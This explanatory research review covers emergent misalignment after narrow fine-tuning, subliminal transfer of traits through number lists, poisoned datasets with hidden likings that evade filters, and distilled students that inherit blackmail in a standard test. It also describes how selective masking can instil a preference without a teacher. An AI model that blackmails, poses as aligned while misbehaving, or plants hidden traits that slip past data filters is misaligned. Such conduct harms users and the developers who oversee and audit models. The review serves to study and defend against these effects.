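Li and colleagues reasoned that a general evil persona would misbehave regardless of how close a prompt was to the training data. They compared assistants fine-tuned on insecure code with the original assistants given either an evil system prompt or eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the rank correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure code.

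| Assistant | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Only fine-tuning produced the pattern in all four assistants, although the evil system prompt produced it just as strongly in Olmo. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

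The comparison is less decisive than it looks. An assistant that has just read eight evil answers generalises from those answers, so the relevant distance is from them, not from the insecure code. An evil system prompt is also present in every conversation, whereas a fine-tuned model has no such prompt. A persona that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data would produce the pattern that Li and colleagues found.

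Dubiński and colleagues trained models that behave this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary chat. At most 0.4 per cent of this model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 25 per cent when the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as Python code.

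These results fit the distance account, but distance doesn't explain what the answers contain. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misbehaviour was worse than anything in the training data. A persona would explain this more naturally than a habit of poisoning fish dishes. The persona may appear when prompts resemble the training data and then determine what the model does.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that the context can control a persona in this way. They used unrelated web text to train models to answer the same way with and without a particular system prompt. This brought the internal representations of the two contexts closer together, and habits the models later learned under the prompt spread more widely.

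Another finding is less clear evidence against a single, consistent villainous persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen assistant on six flawed datasets. Of the resulting models that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. A deceptive persona might also claim to be aligned, so self-description is a weak test unless researchers can tell a lie from a confused self-image.

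### Random tokens at the end of a prompt

Neither account easily explains why meaningless changes to a prompt can have large effects. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight original test questions and sampled 30 answers to each version. The spread in evilness across versions of a question averaged 51.5 to 74.1 points, depending on the model. Some of this is chance, because averages of 30 sampled answers differ even when the prompt is the same.

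Distance from the training data did not predict these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. Li and colleagues therefore replaced it with a direction *v* fitted to the evilness scores from the main test. If *x* is the base model's activations for a prompt, averaged over the tokens of its answer, and *y* is the fine-tuned model's score, the fit minimises the average of

((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*v* − *y*)²

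plus a penalty for making *v* large. Predictions from *v* had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with the effects of random tokens, and 0.33 to 0.42 with those of paraphrases. Some of the variation is therefore systematic.

This success weakens the original argument. A developer can calculate the distance before fine-tuning, but fitting *v* requires scores from a model that is already misaligned. The improved explanation also relies on a direction in activation space that predicts evil answers, much like the directions that persona researchers look for. Li and colleagues did not steer or ablate *v*, so we don't know whether the misbehaviour depends on it.

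### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A small linear model illustrates why a narrow lesson might spread according to similarity. Suppose a model's tendency to answer badly is *w*ᵀ*x*, where *x* is the activations for a prompt and the weights *w* start at zero. A medical question has activations (3, 1), where the first number is high for any request for help and the second is above zero only for medicine. Fine-tuning has to raise the tendency on this question to 1. Gradient descent does this with the smallest possible change in the weights,

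*w* = *x*/|*x*|² = (0.3, 0.1).

A request for help with another subject has activations (3, 0), so the tendency on it rises to 0.9. The weights (0, 1) would restrict the change to medicine, but they are more than three times as large. In general, the tendency on another prompt *y* rises by *x*ᵀ*y*/|*x*|², which equals the cosine similarity when the two activation vectors have the same length.

Real networks are not linear, but experiments on them have produced a similar result. Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they found that general misalignment is more stable and has a lower loss than misalignment restricted to the training task, and that it has more influence on text like that used in pretraining. The last finding connects the two accounts,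 because if pretraining has already given the network a widely useful direction for harmful behaviour, fine-tuning can easily lower its loss by moving along that direction.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. If some schedules led to a narrow solution, a few runs should have matched the training loss of others while staying much better aligned on unrelated questions. On the larger question sets, the biggest alignment gap between runs with similar training loss was only about two to five points out of 100. Changing the schedule did not find a narrow solution, though one may still be reachable by other means.

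The same study measured how much a model's earlier state matters. The purely pretrained model's scores correlated at about 0.30 with the misaligned model's scores on the same questions. Activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in later scores. These predictions did not use the fine-tuning data, so some questions must be riskier for reasons other than their similarity to it. But the earlier state does not fully determine the outcome, because Zhang and colleagues found that harmful datasets did not all affect the same questions equally.

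Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning changed the activations for training prompts and test prompts. The more a test prompt overlapped with the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar the two changes were. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84 per cent of the variation in similarity, whereas overlap with random directions explained about 3 per cent. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26 per cent. The experiment supports the mechanism in the linear example, but it used only two Qwen assistants and measured changes in activations, not misbehaviour.

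Overlap between features may add to the effect. A network can encode more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so the directions of different features can't all be at right angles. If fine-tuning moves the activations five units along one feature, another feature with a cosine of 0.3 to it also rises by 1.5 units. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2026 study of this geometry by Gouki Minegishi and colleagues compared the training data with a harmful direction and confirmed that their shared geometry pushes a model towards harmful answers. On this view, persona features can become stronger without the model inferring anything about who is speaking.

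*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* provides the most direct test of similarity, using cases where well-behaved training data led to misbehaviour elsewhere. For example, training on advice to researchers to keep their data taught models to recommend keeping app users' private data. Subtracting the average representation of the test prompts from the training prompts' activations during fine-tuning made the two less similar. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings, although the models also learned the training answers somewhat less well. The paper distinguishes this effect from emergent misalignment because the bad behaviour stayed within one subject. The results show that similarity can cause a habit to spread, but not that it causes broader misbehaviour.

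### Predictions that still divide the accounts

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the rival accounts can't yet be tested against each other because each relies on different data, models and training methods. Their benchmark applies the same training and scoring to eight open models and 13 datasets, and measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, from flattery to deception. Models with the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways. In 68 per cent of pairs with identical rates on the original eight questions, at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. These differences could be explained by several personas or by habits that depend on the dataset.

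*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that bad examples from several fields are stronger evidence of a bad character than bad examples from one, so the same amount of bad data should cause more misalignment when it covers more fields. Covering four fields raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than expected, but the increase in the rate of such answers was not statistically significant. The similarity account could also predict more misalignment from broader data, because data from four fields will be close to more test prompts.

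Varying the apparent intent behind the code distinguishes better between the accounts. In the original comparison, insecure code caused much less misalignment when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason. However, adding a reason also changes the prompts, which may change how similar they are to the test questions. The result also did not hold in the Qwen assistant that provided the evidence for a shared subspace, where 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the version with a legitimate reason.

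A cleaner experiment would keep the training prompts identical and change only the character that the answers suggest. One dataset would contain harmful advice that reads like an honest mistake, and the other would contain the same false claims from a speaker who plainly doesn't care about the user. Judges would need to confirm that the answers were equally harmful. Because the prompts are the same, every test prompt would be equally far from both datasets. If both versions caused equally broad misalignment, similarity between prompts would be the better explanation. If the callous version caused much broader misalignment, the persona account would explain a difference that distance between prompts could not.

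Researchers should repeat the experiment in advice and code formats, with several training runs for each dataset, and test the models on equally open-ended prompts that vary in their similarity to the fine-tuning data. They should also measure activity along persona directions found before fine-tuning. If this activity falls as prompts become less similar, and restoring it on those prompts brings back the misbehaviour, then similarity probably acts by controlling where the persona appears. If similar prompts still produce broad misbehaviour after researchers ablate those directions, the model must have learned it in some other way.

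## Traits passed on through apparently unrelated data

The training examples behind emergent misalignment have flaws that a reader can see. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that shows no visible sign of it. A model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. They called this subliminal learning, and Nature published the work in 2026.

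### From owls to numbers and back

The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the one that learns from it is the student. As Graphcore's *Subliminal Learning* explains, the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Give one copy of a model the trait, through a system prompt or by fine-tuning. This copy is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher respond to unrelated prompts, for instance by continuing a sequence such as "845, 778, 982".
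3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what remains, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The effect also appeared when the trait was a favourite tree or misalignment, rather than a favourite animal. It also appeared when the data was code or written reasoning, rather than numbers.

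Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on a Qwen assistant, using 10,000 lists per dataset. Before fine-tuning, the assistant mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, the figure rose to as much as 50.4 per cent with the default system prompt and 97.9 per cent with a different one. Preferences for cats, eagles and owls also passed to the student, but one for dolphins didn't, and a Llama assistant picked up none of the preferences.

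One possible explanation is that the filter missed something. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the training data might still have contained meaningful references to the trait. Cloud answered that even the model that wrote the lists could do no better than chance at telling which numbers went with which trait. A stronger reply is that the effect occurs only when teacher and student derive from the same base model, as Cloud says in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. If the lists contained meaningful references, any capable student should have been able to learn from them.

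### Why a small step cannot oppose the teacher's

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. The core of the proof has four steps. Let the teacher and student both start with weights *θ*₀, and let the teacher's weights become *θ*₀ + *Δ*_T, where *Δ*_T is small. Let *f* be the network's outputs on the training prompts, and let *J* be the table of slopes of those outputs with respect to each weight at *θ*₀.

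1. The teacher's outputs are approximately *f*(*θ*₀) + *JΔ*_T.
2. The student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At *θ*₀, the gradient of this loss is −*J*ᵀ*JΔ*_T.
3. One step of gradient descent, with step size *η*, therefore changes the student's weights by *Δ*_S = *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*_T.
4. Multiplying the two changes together gives

   *Δ*_Tᵀ*Δ*_S = *η*|*JΔ*_T|² ≥ 0.

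The angle between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore at most 90 degrees. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step towards answering "owl", then to a first approximation the student's step can't make "owl" less likely. The argument doesn't depend on the subject of the training prompts. Language models use a different loss, but it only adds a non-negative weighting, so the conclusion is the same.

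Suppose a model has two weights. Its output on number prompts is *w*₁ + *w*₂, and its score for "owl" is 3*w*₁ − *w*₂. The teacher takes a step of (0.3, −0.1), which raises the owl score by 1.0 and the number output by 0.2. The student is trained only on the number output, and gradient descent matches it with a step of (0.1, 0.1). This raises the student's owl score by 0.2, a fifth of the teacher's change. In another model the owl score might be *w*₂ − 3*w*₁, and the same step would lower it by 0.2. In a real network, the slopes (how much each output changes with each weight) depend on the current weights, so a student that starts from different weights has different slopes and the guarantee no longer applies.

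Even with a shared start, the theorem promises little. The product can be zero, as it is when the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the training prompts. And ordinary fine-tuning departs from the assumptions in several ways:

- **Many steps.** The theorem covers only one. Kitkana, in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a small image classifier with extra outputs that stood for no digit. A student that imitated only those extra outputs still acquired a trait of the teacher's, and Kitkana attributes this to gradients that stayed aligned as training went on.
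- **Sampled tokens.** The student sees the tokens the teacher picked and not the probabilities behind them. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* treats this as the real puzzle. Over many random samples the average gradient is the same as for the full probabilities, which might seem to solve it. But Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed on best when the teacher always picked its most likely token.
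- **A prompted teacher.** A system prompt leaves the weights alone, so strictly *Δ*_T is zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers a way round this. In two open models, the teacher's system prompt had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the activations, and the student's behaviour came from learning a similar vector. Adding a fixed vector is much like making a small change to the weights, so the theorem may apply roughly after all.

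### Linked tokens, decisive tokens and the word "Qwen"

The theorem doesn't explain which numbers affect the student, or through which part of the network. Zur and colleagues suggested token entanglement as the explanation in 2025. The output matrix *U* has more rows than the activations have dimensions, so the rows for different tokens overlap, like features in superposition. If the rows have length one and those for "owl" and "087" have a cosine of 0.2, moving the final activations one unit along the row for "087" also raises the score of "owl" by 0.2. A student that learns to write "087" more often would then also name owls more often.

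*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested this causally. The researchers trained a student, kept the rest of the network fixed, and swapped the trait token's row for substitutes. The trait leaked only when the substitute row overlapped with the trait's neighbours, and the score tended to rise more when the overlap was larger (a rank correlation of 0.73 across 27 rows). This is good evidence that the link exists, but the effect on number lists was small, and the researchers don't claim that entanglement is the main route for preferences.

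Simon Schrodi and colleagues emphasised a few decisive tokens instead. At most points in a list, the teacher and the student would write the same digit. According to Nief and colleagues, the transfer disappeared when the loss excluded the tokens on which the two disagree. This is also causal evidence. It concerns where the signal is in the data, whereas entanglement concerns how the network turns that signal into a preference, so both explanations could be true.

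Experiments by Nief and colleagues suggest that entanglement is not enough to explain how the traits are passed on. The researchers varied the system prompt that accompanied the number lists and the prompt they used when asking about animals. The table gives the highest rate of wolf answers across eight adapter sizes.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested with no prompt |
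|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

The preference transferred strongly only when the prompts matched and named an assistant. The rates of about 20 per cent under the ChatGPT prompt probably don't reflect transfer, since they were almost the same whichever of the other two prompts accompanied the lists. The output matrix is the same under every prompt, so links between its rows can't by themselves explain these differences.

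The researchers then switched the fine-tuning on and off at particular tokens. For cats and eagles, leaving it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, and leaving it on at every other token removed nearly all of it. The student seems to have tied the teacher's preference to a word that was present in every training example. If the student learns one fixed vector, a word that is always there would be a convenient place to add it.

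They call the whole effect an artefact of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each table of weights *W*₀ and learns a small correction,

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

where *B* and *A* are narrow tables, *r* (the rank) is their width and *α* sets the size of the correction. With the Qwen prompt, wolf answers rose from 9.1 per cent at rank 4 to 50.4 per cent at rank 32, then fell to 10.3 per cent at rank 512. With ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the effect disappeared.

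"Artefact" may be too strong a word. Kitkana's classifier shows something similar in a small network. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA. The finding does mean that subliminal learning is fragile in open models. The effect is also easy to overstate, because training on numbers can shift a model's favourites in any direction. In the table, two of the rates under the Qwen prompt are well below the original 8.9 per cent. A researcher who tries many animals and settings and reports only those that worked will find some apparent transfers by chance. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* proposes a method for avoiding this selection.

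### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a small Llama assistant's favourite animal without using a teacher model. They used a random number generator to make lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, each equally likely, and chose which of the numbers to train the assistant on.

1. They fine-tuned the assistant on all the lists.
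2. For each number in the lists, they estimated how much training on it would push the resulting model towards answering "elephant" and away from 16 other animals. The estimate is an influence function without the curvature term, so it is just the product of two gradients.
3. They returned to the original assistant and trained it on the same lists, but masked the numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. A masked number stays in the text for the model to read but adds nothing to the loss.

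The original assistant named the elephant 17 per cent of the time. Masking a selected 27 per cent of the numbers raised the rate to 80 per cent. Masking the same share at random left it near the original rate, and masking the numbers that favoured elephants lowered it to about zero. The same procedure raised the rate for cats from 2 to 54 per cent but barely changed the rate for polar bears. All rates are averages over five training runs.

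The lists contained no information about elephants. That information came from the model's own gradients and entered the training through the choice of what to mask. Data cleaning is also a choice of what to leave out, so it could have the same effect. This would require a filter to line up with the model's gradients by accident, which seems unlikely for any particular animal, but removing only meaningless examples doesn't guarantee that a filter is neutral.

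When Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily, from 1 per cent with the most favourable tenth masked to 50 per cent with the least favourable masked. So in this experiment the effect was spread over many numbers rather than confined to a decisive few. It was strongest in models that have a single token for a number such as 704, as one would expect if whole numbers are entangled with animals. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and say they are unsure why it works.

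They also found that the effective numbers differ between models, even those trained with the same recipe but a different random seed or data order. The stage of training matters too. When they scored the numbers with the original assistant instead of the one already fine-tuned on the lists, masking raised the elephant rate only to 25–28 per cent. So nobody could compile a list of elephant numbers and check datasets against it.

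Like a mask, which gives some tokens no weight, rewards in reinforcement learning weight some answers more than others. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared pairs of training runs that began from the same model but were rewarded by judges with different hidden traits. The student's first step depends on whether the judge's trait slightly raises the scores of answers that would also move the student towards that trait. The trait accounted for only 0.4 to 4 per cent of the judges' total effect on the student, yet the part of the scores common to both judges did not overwhelm it. An audit like OpenAI's, which compared the rewards of answers with and without the word "goblin", would probably miss such a pattern, because the favoured answers need not share a word.

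### Inherited traits that survive filtering

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, a practice called distillation. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers) looks at three traits of Gemini that came from distillation: negative emotion when users keep telling it that it is wrong, disbelief that the year is 2026, and blackmail in Anthropic's test. Removing the examples that displayed a trait worked surprisingly poorly.

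To find out why, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different answers to them. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student model showed both the blackmail and the confusion about dates. When they were the answers Olmo had originally learned from, it mostly didn't. The prompts were identical, so the difference came from the answers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on where the answers came from.

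They then looked for the subset of the data responsible for each behaviour. For blackmail, it was the 540 prompts on which either model's answer involved role-play. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to produce blackmail. Replacing only these answers in the Gemini data with Olmo's removed it, but deleting the 540 prompts and their answers had almost no effect. The 734 prompts with answers that mentioned a date gave the same pattern for date confusion.

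Arthur Conmy replicated the blackmail result with open models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. The teacher was a Gemma model that blackmailed almost every time, and the student was an Nvidia assistant that did so in 4.7 per cent of runs.

| Training data | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| 20,000 answers by Gemma | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts, with answers by a Qwen model | 8.7% |

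Deleting the role-play examples leaves the student with none to follow, so it presumably extrapolates from the teacher's other answers. Replacing them gives it different examples to follow. Similarly, if the mail-order firm deletes its refund conversations but leaves in hundreds of others in which staff gave customers whatever they wanted, it should expect its model to extrapolate from those. Replacing the refund conversations with new ones in which staff ask for the order number would probably work better.

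The role-play answers are therefore a cause of the blackmail but not a necessary one, since other answers can cause it without them. As with the stories that improved Claude's behaviour, a successful fix is weak evidence of where the behaviour came from. In the reverse swap, a few hundred Gemini answers among thousands of Olmo's were enough to bring the blackmail back, which is much better evidence.

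Stricter filtering seems to do little to stop traits from being passed on. Conmy fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model on answers from a Gemma model prone to expressing despair, after removing every answer that a judge had flagged for negative emotion. Combining several judges' flags nearly doubled the number removed, from 1,011 to 1,988 out of 20,000, but the student's score on a ten-point scale of negative emotion fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. In another experiment, a Llama model learned from a Qwen teacher that often repeated the Chinese government's position. A filter for sensitive Chinese topics removed only four of 20,000 answers, and the student still denied about 35 per cent of the documented facts in the test, compared with 1 per cent before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered the rate to about 5 per cent.

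Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because teacher and student came from different starting models in all these cases. Google DeepMind adds that the students' rates of these behaviours followed the teachers' only loosely, with less date confusion than the teacher but more blackmail. A persona explanation, in which the student adopts the character behind the answers, is harder to rule out. Conmy tested a simple version, in which the Qwen student had come to identify as Gemma and so behaved as Gemma is known to. Removing from the training data every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but its own answers were as despairing as before.

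Google DeepMind has a more ordinary explanation for the blackmail. Gemini readily role-plays, the student learns to do the same, and the blackmail test gives it a role to play. If that is right, the relevant examples were visible in the training data, but someone searching for threats or coercion would have had no reason to flag harmless role-play.

### Identifying a trait nobody has named

A filter needs a description of what to remove. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) introduced GradDiff, a method that looks for the hidden trait without such a description. The paper tests it on Phantom Transfer, a collection of datasets in which a teacher model with a secret liking for something answers ordinary requests. Student models trained on these answers acquire the liking even after filters have removed the overt references to it.

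Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes an experiment in which a Gemma assistant served as both teacher and student. Each of the 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart, and the four hidden subjects were Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the UK. The GradDiff method, as its name suggests, works with differences in gradients. The features it picked out had labels for US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. A rival method based on activations produced labels less obviously related to the subjects.

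Given the label for British spelling, the trait may not have been well hidden, since a plain word count might have found it. Conmy worries more generally that Phantom Transfer's filters may miss associations such as the one between London and rain.

Rosser and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which answers to swap with their twins. The table shows how often the student then mentioned the hidden subject.

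| Method of choosing | 1% of the poisoned answers made clean | Half of the clean answers made poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic (their new attribution method) | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC (the method it builds on) | 37% | 9% |
| LLM judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random choice | 61% | 0% |

Without any swaps, the poisoned data gave a rate of 63 per cent. The LLM judge, which had only the wording of the answers, was only slightly better than chance at removing the trait, even though the trait was known by then. The last column also shows that the combination of answers matters, since a random half of the poisoned answers had no effect, while a well-chosen half had slightly more effect than the complete set. The effect of the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used to teach a model German also depended on what else was in the training data.

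The paper describes its test as unrealistically favourable. A developer with real training data would seldom have a clean counterpart for every answer. The methods are also slow and expensive.

Traits are even harder to detect in number lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) ran such data through the original model and found no sign of the animal in the activations. When the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, the gradients did line up with that vector, but the researchers say they probably wouldn't have recognised the signal if they hadn't already had the vector. When the preference came from a system prompt, neither the gradients nor the activations were useful.

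The trait is easier to find after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested a search method on the text encoders of image generators, on the premise that a student's weight changes should promote the trait's name. It ranked 12,688 English words by how strongly the changes promoted them, and all 30 students' traits came at or near the top. This method doesn't need access to the training data, but it can find only traits that have a name. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) averages a student's weight changes across several datasets from one teacher. Changes specific to each task tend to cancel, while those the teacher always adds remain. If the trait's part of the average is at least *κ* times as large as the part for shared skills, everything other than the trait makes up at most about 1/*κ*² of the average's squared length, or 11 per cent for *κ*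 = 3. The method assumes that the tasks don't require the trait, so it could miss one that was useful for answering the prompts, such as a readiness to play roles.

In all these experiments the data caused the trait, by the same standard as for the refund promises or the phrase "I hope it is correct", because different lists, a different mask or different answers would have produced a different model. But the effect also depended on the student. In the theorem, the student's change is *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*_T, where *J* is a property of the student. The same list can therefore make one model favour owls and leave another unchanged, so the list alone is not enough to determine the result.

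This claim has to be weaker for inherited traits. Models from several families learned them from the same kind of answers, so different networks must process whatever carries the traits in a similar way, and a shrewd enough person might spot it too. So far, though, people have found it by training models on altered data, not by reading. For an unexplained trait, a sensible first test would be to train a student from an unrelated family on the same data. If that student also acquires the trait, the text may be worth searching for a milder or more general habit, such as role-play. If it doesn't, the next place to look is the original student's gradients and weights.
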